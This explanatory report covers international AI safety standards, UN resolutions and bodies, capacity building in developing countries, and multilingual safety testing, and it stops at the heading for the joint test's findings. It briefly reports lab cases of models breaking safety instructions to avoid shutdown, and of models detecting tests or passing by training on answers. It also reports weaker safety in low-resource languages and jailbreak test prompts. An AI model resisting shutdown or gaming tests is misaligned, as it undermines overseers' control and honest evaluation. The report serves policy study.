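# International AI Safety Standards and Capacity Building in Developing Countries

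## What are AI safety standards and AI capacity building, and why do they conflict?

An AI safety standard is an agreed requirement or method for keeping the risks of an artificial intelligence system acceptable. AI capacity building is support with skills, data, computing power and public institutions that lets a country develop, adapt, use, test and govern such systems. In 2024, the member states of the United Nations endorsed both common safety rules for AI and help for developing countries (broadly, low- and middle-income states) to use the technology and have a say in it.

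Very few countries build these systems. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). A safety rule aimed at those few producers can protect a country that imports their products. But it can also price that country's own firms out of the market, require checks for the wrong dangers, or block the country's access to the best systems.

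### Four things called a standard

In AI governance the word "standard" covers at least four different things, and arguments about "international standards" often slide from one to another.

A technical standard is a written specification that specialists agree on, usually in a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage the AI it builds or uses. Companies do most of the drafting because they have the expertise. Following a standard is voluntary at first, but it may become mandatory. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025*, which covers standards of all kinds, describes how buyers write them into contracts and governments write them into procurement rules and then into law.

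Safety evaluations are structured tests of what harmful things a model can or will do. In one type, researchers tell a model it is about to be shut down and record whether it still follows its safety instructions. The United Nations panel reports laboratory cases in which models broke those instructions to avoid shutdown. These testing methods are far from settled. Developers largely design the tests for their own products. Some models can detect that they are being tested, and a model trained on the answers may pass without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

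Binding law is different again because a state enforces it. The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems on the European market to report serious incidents. But the Act relies on voluntary technical standards for much of its detail, so a committee of engineers can end up deciding what the law requires in practice.

Political declarations are the loosest of the four. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, governments adopted a non-binding declaration on inclusive, human-centred AI. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Fortune, 2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations backed it, including the United States and China.

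"Safety" also has no fixed meaning across these forms. The UN AI Advisory Body, a group of outside experts, reviewed the growing number of AI standards for its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024). It found that the organisations issuing them had no agreed definitions of fairness, safety or transparency. Two countries can therefore both require "safe" AI and mean quite different things by it.

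### What capacity consists of

The UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) separates the "foundations" of AI capacity, which are compute, data, models and skills, from its "enablers".

Compute is processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres. A country can adapt an existing model with fairly modest hardware, but training a new advanced model takes an enormous installation. According to the United Nations panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and all other countries had 10%.

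Data here means text, speech and records in local languages and about local matters such as crops or clinics. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but AI development reflects only a small fraction of them. The panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 more now have the social and digital foundations to be meaningfully included, so the shortage of data is partly due to a lack of investment.

Models are costly to build from scratch, and commercial ones can carry substantial licence fees, so the Secretary-General's report emphasizes open and shared models. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A health ministry that runs one can keep patient records in the country, and the producer cannot cut off its access. But anyone else can also download the model and remove its safeguards, and the producer cannot detect or stop this.

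The UN Secretary-General divides people with AI skills into those who can build new models, those who can adapt existing models to a particular problem, and those who can use AI tools in ordinary work. Most countries need many more people who can adapt models or use AI tools than people who can build new models.

The enablers are a national strategy and international cooperation. In 2024, 59% of UN member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. Because a strategy alone does not enable a country to test AI systems, the United Nations panel counts governance, the ability to understand, guide and regulate AI, as a separate part of capacity. It suggests creating national or regional AI safety institutes and seconding technical staff to regulators. The panel found that most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to keep up with the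 technology.

A login to a foreign chatbot provides almost none of this. Access lets people use AI, but the benefits come later, when organisations have the data, skills and routines to make it part of their work. The panel's best example comes from India, where AI has helped to screen over 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and has saved thousands of them from losing their sight. The screening worked because a care network already existed to give patients follow-up treatment. In a district with no eye clinic, the same software would diagnose patients but do little else for them.

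Access without capacity also leaves a country dependent. It may use a foreign model every day but have no practical control over the model's safeguards or its fit with local needs. The UN AI Advisory Body concluded that a country needs some baseline ability to judge AI whether it has "bought, borrowed or built" the technology.

### How the UN came to hold both aims

Two General Assembly resolutions, passed a little over three months apart, brought the aims into the UN. The Assembly adopted the first, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (resolution 78/265), without a vote on 21 March 2024. The United States led the drafting, and its delegate told the Assembly that her country had worked with more than 120 others on the text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence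 towards Global Good*.

Resolution 78/265 leaves out military AI. It defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems as reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, privacy-preserving and "sustainable development oriented", among other qualities, but sets no threshold that a tester could apply. The Assembly encouraged states to support ways of finding, testing and reducing risks before a system's release, and channels for users and outsiders to report misuse and incidents afterwards. It wanted these measures to be internationally interoperable, so that evidence produced under one country's rules could serve under another's. It also called for money, infrastructure and technical help for developing countries. One clause comes close to naming the conflict, saying that the standard of safe AI should "promote, not hinder, digital transformation and equitable access".

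China led the second resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (resolution 78/311), which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024. It puts capacity building ahead of safety standards, the reverse of the first resolution. The Assembly declared that member states should enjoy "equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using AI, and it encouraged training courses, joint research laboratories, capacity-building centres and more finance. It noted that open-source software and open models spread the benefits of AI but also carry risks. The resolution repeats the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" but drops privacy from its definition, and no operative paragraph covers how to test a system or what standard it should meet.

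The United States and China backed each other's resolutions. ABC News, in *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, reported that the American resolution had 123 co-sponsors, including China, and the Chinese one had more than 140. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two complementary. At the same press briefing, he criticized a rule that the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. The Chinese resolution, 78/311, calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, and Fu said such American measures did not foster an inclusive business environment.

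Agreement was probably easier because neither text obliges anyone to do anything. Both provide for technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", so the technology's owner can refuse. They don't entitle developing countries to chips or money, or require any developer or government to pass a safety test.

The Global Digital Compact then put the two aims into one document. The Assembly adopted it in September 2024 as an annex to resolution 79/1. Under its single objective on AI governance, governments agreed to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. They also called on standards bodies to work together on interoperable AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* reproduces their request to the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options"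 for capacity building, which were to take into account the advisory body's idea of a global fund. The Compact did not make either aim depend on the other. A country's duty to meet a standard does not depend on whether it receives help, and donors have no obligation to pay when a new standard raises that country's costs.

The word "sustainability" in the Compact suggests a third aim of limiting the energy, water and materials that AI consumes. In July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI must reduce inequalities and environmental impacts, "not multiply them", according to GDN Online. That is hard for countries that still need to build their data centres.

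### Where the aims help each other, and where they collide

A country that cannot test a system cannot enforce a standard for it. For ordinary goods, enforcement depends on conformity assessment (the testing, inspection and certification by which a firm shows that its product meets a standard) and on accreditation, which checks the testers themselves. According to the World Bank, Ethiopia has fewer than 100 accredited auditors for ISO standards, while Germany has 12,000. If a government in Ethiopia's position copied the EU's AI Act word for word, it would still have to trust a foreign certificate or the developer's own claims. Spending on testers and regulators therefore counts as spending on safety.

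Standards also help capacity building. A common standard saves a small country the work of writing its own, and mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's tests or certificates as its own, saves its firms from proving the same thing twice. Developing countries also have their own reasons to want safe systems. The United Nations panel judges the global South disproportionately vulnerable to the misuse of AI because it has less capacity to limit the damage. This weakens the suspicion that rich countries are imposing their own safety worries on everyone else, but doesn't remove it, because much depends on how governments and companies write, test, price and apply the rules.

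One conflict is over who takes part in setting standards. In 2024, the UN AI Advisory Body examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none. The World Bank found a similar imbalance in ISO's active technical committees, with low-income countries participating in 7% of them and high-income countries in 84%. The absent countries often lack the staff and money to attend, so their weak capacity leads to standards that fit their needs poorly.

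Tests may also fail to fit local conditions. Current models produce unsafe outputs more readily in low-resource languages (those with little machine-readable text to learn from) than in English. Patterns of abuse also vary. The United Nations panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. A model could pass an evaluation built around English emails and credit cards even if it could be used for this kind of scam.

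Meeting a standard and getting certified can also cost a firm in a low- or middle-income country as much as $425,000, the World Bank reports. Regulators who copy the strictest foreign rules without the means to apply them risk uneven enforcement, corruption and markets that only large companies can afford to enter. The World Bank's *International Standards Proliferate, Reshaping Global Economy* (2025) advises that "local ambitions should match local capacity". A country should first adapt international standards, then align with them as its capacity grows, and write its own where it has the expertise. Most of the evidence for this comes from products such as food, vehicles and medicines. It may not fully apply to AI, because a lenient rule for a model that anyone can download may affect people anywhere, while a lenient dairy rule mainly affects the people who drink the milk.

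The hardest conflict is over access. The United Nations panel expects national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models, and it wants the safety gap between closed and open-weight models addressed before the open-weight ones become dangerous. Yet open-weight models are the easiest for a country with little money to adapt, keep and control. More funding could pay for committee seats, tests in more languages and trained auditors, but it would do much less for a government that is denied access to a model, because the restriction is itself the safety measure.

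## Who writes international AI rules, and what has the United Nations changed?

In 2024, the UN AI Advisory Body counted 118 countries outside the main AI governance initiatives. The count shows a large gap, but a narrower one than diplomats and scientists often suggest. They still cite it as evidence that most of the world has no part in writing the rules.

### What the count of 118 covers

The advisory body picked seven initiatives with members from more than one region. Two were sets of AI principles from 2019, one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, a group of mostly rich countries) and one from the G20 group of large economies. The others were the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty between 2022 and 2024, a 2022 declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the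 AI summits at Bletchley Park in Britain (2023) and in Seoul (2024).

A country was a "party" if its government had endorsed the text or, in the case of the treaty, had joined the drafting group. Belonging to the European Union or the African Union was not enough. Slides by the UN AI Advisory Body break the result down by the UN's regional groups:

| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven |
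|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

The choice of initiatives partly explains why only seven countries belonged to all seven. One initiative was a statement by G7 ministers, so no country outside the G7 could have been party to every one. The seven countries were the G7's members: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 68 countries were party to some but not all of the initiatives, and 44 of those were party to only one or two.

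The figure of 118 is more reliable, but the advisory body excluded regional agreements, the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, and a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, to which nearly every country belongs. African countries look almost absent from the table, yet the African Union released an AI strategy in July 2024. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that 49 of the Union's 55 members endorsed a declaration on AI at a summit in April 2025. Poverty does not explain every absence, since nine of the 60 leading AI nations were among the 118.

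Countries can also endorse a text without having helped to write it. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay adhere to the OECD's principles but are not members, so they accepted rules from a body in which they have no vote. By contrast, Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped to negotiate the Council of Europe treaty, but none of them was among its 16 signatories by July 2025. Okolo and Raji argue that real inclusion means helping to originate an agreement, not just being invited to sign a finished one. By that standard, the count of 118 probably understates the gap.

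In other ways, the figure of 118 countries now overstates the exclusion. In July 2026, the United Nations scientific panel on AI credited the figure to the UN's trade and development agency and wrote that the 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions". That is a much broader claim than a lack of endorsements for seven texts in 2024. The same month, 163 countries sent delegations to a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. Only 75 countries are outside the 118, so more than 80 of the 118 must have attended.

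Membership is also uneven in smaller samples. In a 2025 index of 40 countries, only six had signed all five safety declarations it tracked.

### Inside the committee that writes AI standards

The main international committee for AI technical standards is SC 42, which ISO runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission. A country's standards body can join as a participating member, which votes on drafts, or as an observing member, which can read them and comment. In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating members and 16 observers, a total equal to about a quarter of the number of UN member states.

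The list of officers shows more clearly who steers the work. In November 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the parent committee, named the holders of 17 posts in SC 42 and its working groups. National bodies in the United States, Canada, Europe, Japan and Australia had supplied 15 of them. The other two were a Chinese convener and a South African who helped lead a joint group on behalf of ISO's committee on language and terminology. The American National Standards Institute provides the secretariat. Wael William Diab, an American nominee, has chaired SC 42 since its creation, and ISO lists his term as ending in late 2027.

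Some outside organisations can follow SC 42's work through formal liaison. ISO's list includes the European Commission, the European Parliament, several European industry associations, UNESCO and other UN agencies, but no regional organisation from Africa, Asia or Latin America. A few developing countries do attend meetings of SC 42's parent committee. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) recorded South Africa among the members and Peru as an observer at the committee's May 2026 meeting in São Paulo.

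A convener is supposed to find agreement among the experts who attend, so it doesn't follow that the officers write standards to suit their own countries. But attending is expensive. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, took about four years. SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in Tokyo in October 2019, approved the project a year later and published the standard in 2023. A country that wanted to shape it needed people who could follow the drafts throughout that time, in full committee meetings every six months and working-group sessions in between. In 2020 the committee planned its next in-person meetings for France, Russia, Italy, Australia, Israel, Austria and South Korea, although the pandemic then moved several online.

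A standards body with a handful of staff may therefore gain little more than access to the documents by joining SC 42. If low-income countries joined more ISO committees, that alone would not be evidence that they had changed the text of any standard.

### Who holds the evidence

An expert who does attend and wants a stricter test has to show that a danger exists, and the people best placed to show it are usually those who have the models. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the largest known clusters and China has 15%, so few countries are in that position. Within those countries, companies hold most of the models. The United Nations panel reports that the private sector produced 91% of the notable models released in 2025. Single firms also dominate several steps in making AI chips: Nvidia has at least 80% of the world market in design, as does TSMC in the most advanced manufacturing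 and ASML in the machines that manufacturers need.

A Costa Rican co-chair said at the Geneva meeting that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence," according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. She argued that the countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks researchers measure, which benchmarks others accept, and which institutions can certify that a system is safe.

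The link is less direct than her phrase implies. Testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so a university in Nairobi or Lima could do useful safety research with modest hardware. For the leading commercial models, lack of access is often a bigger obstacle than lack of computing power. The Panel reports that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Developers also decide for themselves when a model is too risky to release, without any standard test or outside check. With some newer methods, researchers look for hidden behaviour, such as dishonesty, in the calculations a model makes as it answers. Outsiders can use these methods on a closed model only if its developer gives them access.

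The Panel found that research on AI's economic effects is also skewed towards advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs. Its own example about employment compares two rich countries. American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI have seen a relative fall in employment of roughly 15%, but Danish data show almost no effect. The Panel concludes that a country's institutions can change the effects of the same technology. If that is right, neither result is much help to a labour minister in a country where most people work informally.

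### How the UN created a panel and a dialogue

In 2024 the advisory body proposed seven measures to address these gaps: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network for capacity building, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office within the UN. Governments accepted the panel and the dialogue in principle that September, in the Global Digital Compact, but took another 11 months to settle the details. The General Assembly created both by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325.

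That consensus involved some compromise, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations. He added that this was not a retreat from its demands for capacity building and a real part in AI processes. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, said the EU had consistently prioritized the panel's scientific independence and a dialogue that included more than governments.

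Under the resolution, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) has 40 members. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, they must publish a yearly assessment of the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. They may also write shorter briefs on subjects they choose. The first, on capacity, came out in November 2026. The Panel reviews existing research and does not recommend policies. UN staff support the Panel, but the UN does not review or approve its findings.

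The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting of all member states with companies, academics and civil society groups. Participants hear the Panel's findings and compare national approaches. The advisory body had instead asked for two meetings a year, where governments would also voluntarily share any serious AI incident that had exceeded their own agencies' capacity to respond.

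More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Panel. The Secretary-General chose 40 for their expertise, while also considering the balance of regions, disciplines and sexes, and no country could have more than two members. Seventeen are nationals of low- or middle-income countries, and eight of those are African. The members' nationalities are spread far more widely than those of SC 42's officers. Nationality is only a rough guide to where someone works, though. Okolo and Raji describe how better pay and equipment draw researchers from poorer countries to institutions abroad.

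The members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. At their first meeting, in March 2026, they elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa.

### The vote on the Panel's members

The consensus of August 2025 did not last until the appointments. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 nominees, and the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Republic reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The other 72 member states cast no recorded vote.

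The United States opposed the Panel and the Dialogue altogether. Its delegate called them a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Neither body can regulate anything, so the complaint seems to be about what they might lead to.

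Ukraine's delegate supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, who he said had links to Russian institutions, including a role managing a leading state-owned bank. Uruguay, speaking this time for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that there was a vote at all.

Even supporters wanted different things from the Panel. China's delegate urged it to treat capacity building as a "core issue". The United Kingdom's delegate asked the members to agree on procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements, and then to publish them. The British request matters for poorer countries too, because a government with few experts has to take much of the Panel's work on trust.

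The vote could not stop the Panel, and two Americans sit on it. But the vote exposed the Panel's dependence on existing evidence, much of it produced in the United States. The Panel cannot order a company to hand over test results, and a hostile American government could make voluntary cooperation harder to get, although there is no sign of this so far.

### What the Panel had to say

The Panel presented a preliminary report in Geneva on 6 July 2026, less than five months after the appointments. Its members broadly agreed on the contents, though none had to endorse every point. Their most important finding for the question of who writes the rules was that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. They also found no common way of managing AI risks across jurisdictions and no comparable standards for evaluating models. They think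 training advanced AI has become so demanding that groups of countries may have to pool their data, money, computing power, energy and skilled people.

The report is a valuable shared starting point for governments, especially those that could never commission such a report themselves. Ministers from a small island state and from the United States can now argue from the same evidence. But the report can only be as broad as the research it reviews, which the Panel admits comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings. The Panel has eight African members but still has few African studies to review, and more diverse membership cannot fix that without money for research.

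AI is also advancing so fast that a yearly report will be out of date for part of every year. In the 16 months before the Panel wrote, the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for general-purpose AI, rose from 8% to 45%. The shorter briefs could help if the Panel's members, who also have other jobs, find time to write them.

### What governments and others wanted in Geneva

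The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, more than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers. More than 1,000 companies, universities, civil society groups and other organisations also took part.

The discussions had four themes: what AI offers and what it may do to societies, how to narrow the divide between countries, how governments can cooperate on rules, and how people can keep oversight of AI systems. The organisers had prepared for six months and collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose submissions put capacity building first. Most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, helped run the Dialogue's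 secretariat.

This difference is probably the clearest evidence that the UN's two aims have different supporters. However, the submissions were voluntary, so they are not a representative sample. A ranking also shows little about how strongly anyone feels. A health minister who puts capacity first may still want strict safety tests, and may see trained testers as the way to get them. And because most UN members are developing countries, a combined result for governments could easily hide a split between rich and poor ones.

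Still, the result helps explain why the UN's resolutions cover capacity much more than testing. Governments negotiate and vote on those texts, while the companies, researchers and campaigners who put safety first can speak at the Dialogue but have no vote in the Assembly. If an international safety standard depended only on an Assembly majority, its supporters would probably have to attach money or technical help to it.

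Afterwards, the Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary with four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Persistent gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data, skills and institutions shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
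- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and in particular the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to bring different approaches closer together.

These are the co-chairs' observations, and no government has to act on them. Developing countries can be fairly pleased with the list, since the first two points take up their main demand. People worried about the most capable models got less. One of the next day's co-chairs recalled that Secretary-General António Guterres had called at the opening for common baselines for such models and common methods to verify them, but none of the four points includes either.

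In more than 500 of the submissions, contributors asked for the process to continue after July. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the next session for 3–4 May 2027 in New York. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea will chair it. Governments will also review the Global Digital Compact in 2027 and could then change what the two bodies do.

### What neither body can do

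The Panel cannot set rules, enforce standards or tell governments what policy to adopt, and the Dialogue is not a regulator either. Neither can make a developer submit a model for testing, withdraw an unsafe one or pay for the harm it causes, and a country that ignores both breaks no obligation. The United Nations reasonably presents these limits as part of the design, since governments would have fought much harder over the Panel's members and wording if the Panel had been able to recommend binding rules.

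The rules themselves still come from outside the UN. At the UN's most inclusive meeting on AI, held in Geneva, a moderator asked two speakers which existing texts could serve as a common foundation for AI governance. Japan's representative chose the OECD principles and the Hiroshima Process, a voluntary code of conduct that Japan developed with the other G7 countries. The other speaker, from the Indian technology company Infosys, mentioned the OECD, ISO and EU law, along with databases of AI standards. The texts they named were mostly written by smaller groups than the UN.

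The UN has therefore changed who hears the evidence, who can question it and who is present when governments discuss AI, but it has so far done little to change who drafts the texts that others follow. That may change in the longer run if officials who meet every year and read the same evidence form blocs, ask for seats on technical committees or refuse to adopt foreign rules unchanged. Only one session has been held, so there is no way yet to tell whether they will.

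### Should everyone write the rules, or a capable few?

Supporters of universal participation usually argue first from legitimacy. They say that AI systems cross borders and affect people whose governments had no say in their design, so those governments should help decide what is acceptable. This is a good reason to give every country a voice, but it is not evidence that the resulting rules would work better.

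A more practical reason is coverage, since even a strict agreement among 20 rich countries would leave developers many other places to go. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, warned in Geneva that developers may move their activities to countries with weaker oversight. The advisory body argued in its full report, published by the UN in September 2024, that an absolute ban on some use of AI could work only if countries everywhere accepted it and someone monitored compliance.

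Local knowledge matters too, because someone drafting a standard in Brussels or Washington may overlook dangers in other regions without any hostility. The advisory body found that the big initiatives had paid little attention to some subjects that matter greatly in certain regions, such as access to computing power, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in war. The African Union's strategy has a category for environmental risks, which Okolo and Raji connect with Africa's experience of pollution from mining and oil, and another for risks to African values, including the loss of indigenous knowledge. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by how dangerous their uses are and has no equivalent categories.

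Small groups move faster. The UN took 22 months to get from an agreement in principle to the first Dialogue, which produced a summary. The summit series went from the Bletchley declaration to the Seoul one in about six months. The advisory body accepted that selective groups make sense early on, when governments are still experimenting and differ in how comfortable they are with the technology, but thought these groups should give way to global representation as governance matures.

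They also have the experts. By September 2024, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU had set up AI safety institutes or similar offices. A meeting of these few could discuss in detail how to test a model for dangerous abilities, while a meeting of 163 delegations, most of them from countries without such an office, has to be more general.

The strongest argument for small groups is leverage over developers. A government can force a company to act only if it can reach the company's offices, chips or customers. The United States can reach most of the leading laboratories, while Kenya and Paraguay cannot, and 117 votes in the General Assembly do not make up for that. A large market also gives some leverage. Okolo and Raji describe how companies and governments far from Europe follow EU rules, an influence known as the "Brussels effect". A bloc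 such as the African Union might use its market in the same way, but it would need common rules and the staff to enforce them.

Small groups do not always use their leverage, however. Of the seven initiatives in the advisory body's sample, only the Council of Europe's produced a treaty that binds its parties. The others led to voluntary principles, codes and declarations. Small groups are faster than the UN and know more, but their record supports their case less than their potential does, because they have mostly been just as reluctant as the UN to bind anyone.

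The existing groups are also the wrong ones for controlling the most advanced AI. Every country with a perfect score in the 2024 count belongs to the G7, which excludes China. A safety agreement among like-minded democracies would therefore leave out the second most important producer of advanced AI.

The advisory body noted in a footnote that the cost of any given AI system falls over time, while the cost of the most advanced systems keeps rising. Very few actors can build a frontier model, so an agreement among very few governments could cover its development. A year or two later, people almost anywhere may be able to run a model with similar abilities, and rules for its use will then need nearly every country to take part.

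Developing countries therefore have most to offer, and most to lose, in rules on how people use AI in clinics, banks, schools, elections and phone scams. Excluding them would make those rules worse. The success of a deal to limit frontier models, however, would depend first on the United States and China. Other countries would still need a way to check that the deal protected them too, and an independent scientific panel could help. But the deal would require the United States, which in February 2026 voted against appointing a purely advisory body.

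## Do AI safety tests hold in other languages and local conditions?

AI safety test results hold only partly in other languages and local conditions. Models that refuse dangerous requests in English refuse them less reliably in many other languages, and most safety tests leave out some of the dangers that people in poorer countries face. A government that accepts a foreign test result may therefore get less protection from it than the country where the testing took place.

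*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites 2024 work by Deng and colleagues, who found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when the user had no bad intent.

### Why a pass in English may not carry over

Developers use mostly English examples to train models to refuse harmful requests, and rely on the models to apply that training in other languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal. In most model-language pairs, harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili produced less than 10% of the signal that English prompts did. The researchers think the models recognised what the prompts were about but did not connect this with refusing. The finding helps explain the gap in safety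 between languages, but it does not measure how often models give harmful answers.

The tests often start in English too, and translation can change a prompt's meaning. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt about forging handwriting whose Malay version used the verb *menyalin*, which just means "copy". A model that helps someone copy handwriting has not failed a test about forgery. Guard models, separate programs that screen prompts and answers for danger, have a similar weakness. Some now cover 17 or even 119 languages, but their makers relied heavily on machine translations of English safety data.

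A large test produces more answers than people can read, so testers usually have another AI model grade them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a study across 28 languages in which these graders struggled with harm that depends on context, such as subtle bias. When a grader misses such harm, an unsafe model can pass the test.

A test covers only the dangers its writers thought of, even if it is translated and graded perfectly. A card-fraud test translated into Swahili, for example, would show only how the model handles card fraud in Swahili. To learn whether the model would help with the East African mobile-money scam in the United Nations panel's example, a tester has to know how people there send money by phone and what a convincing message sounds like in their language.

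### How large is the gap?

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the research, finds that models are consistently less safe in low-resource languages. The size of the gap is much less certain, because it varies with the model, the prompts and the grader.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the same 75 prompts in English and five other languages. An automated grader found no unsafe answers in English and 35 among the 375 answers in the other languages (9.3%), with rates from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. Because only 75 prompts were in English, the true English rate could be as high as about 4%. The grader may also have made mistakes, and no Yoruba speaker checked the six answers behind an unusually high rate on one group of Yoruba prompts.

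*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models with 400 prompts, each in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and had people label the answers for harm, helpfulness and comprehension. Most models refused less often and gave harmful answers more often in the two Nigerian languages. Many of the answers that looked safe, especially in Yoruba, were safe only because the model had not understood the question. In Pidgin, models were least likely to block cultural stereotyping.

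*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of accidental safety on a larger scale, with about 2,000 prompts in each of ten African languages. Models often failed to help with dangerous requests because they knew the language too poorly, not because they refused. A simple count of harmful answers would make such models look safe.

The guard models also did badly. Azime and colleagues tested only whether they could tell safe prompts from unsafe ones, and nearly half the models scored 53% or less on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed dangers and false alarms. Random guessing would have scored around 50%, because about half the prompts were unsafe by design.

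### The international network's joint tests

Governments have also jointly tested models in different languages through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government announced the new name after a meeting in San Diego and became the network's coordinator.

The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Kenya is the only low- or middle-income member. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* reported at the founding that it was also the only African member. India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil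 are not members.

The network's first joint exercise was a trial run on a single model before the founding meeting. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led it to learn how several countries could test a model together, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, which was about languages, and every member except the United States took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry.

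#### How the language test worked

The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (the language's own name for Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts, some of them harmless:

| Harm category | Prompts | What an acceptable answer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 251 | Resist attempts to override the model's rules |
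| Privacy | 148 | Avoid helping anyone expose private information |
| Intellectual property | 100 | Avoid encouraging plagiarism or piracy |
| Violent crime | 100 | Avoid encouraging or enabling violence |
| Non-violent crime | 100 | Avoid enabling crimes such as money laundering |

The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. For some languages, the institutes translated only part of the set. Singapore's institute ran the prompts through both models and had a third model grade the answers. People from the national institutes then graded the answers in their own languages, and their judgement counted whenever they disagreed with the third model.

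#### What the institutes found

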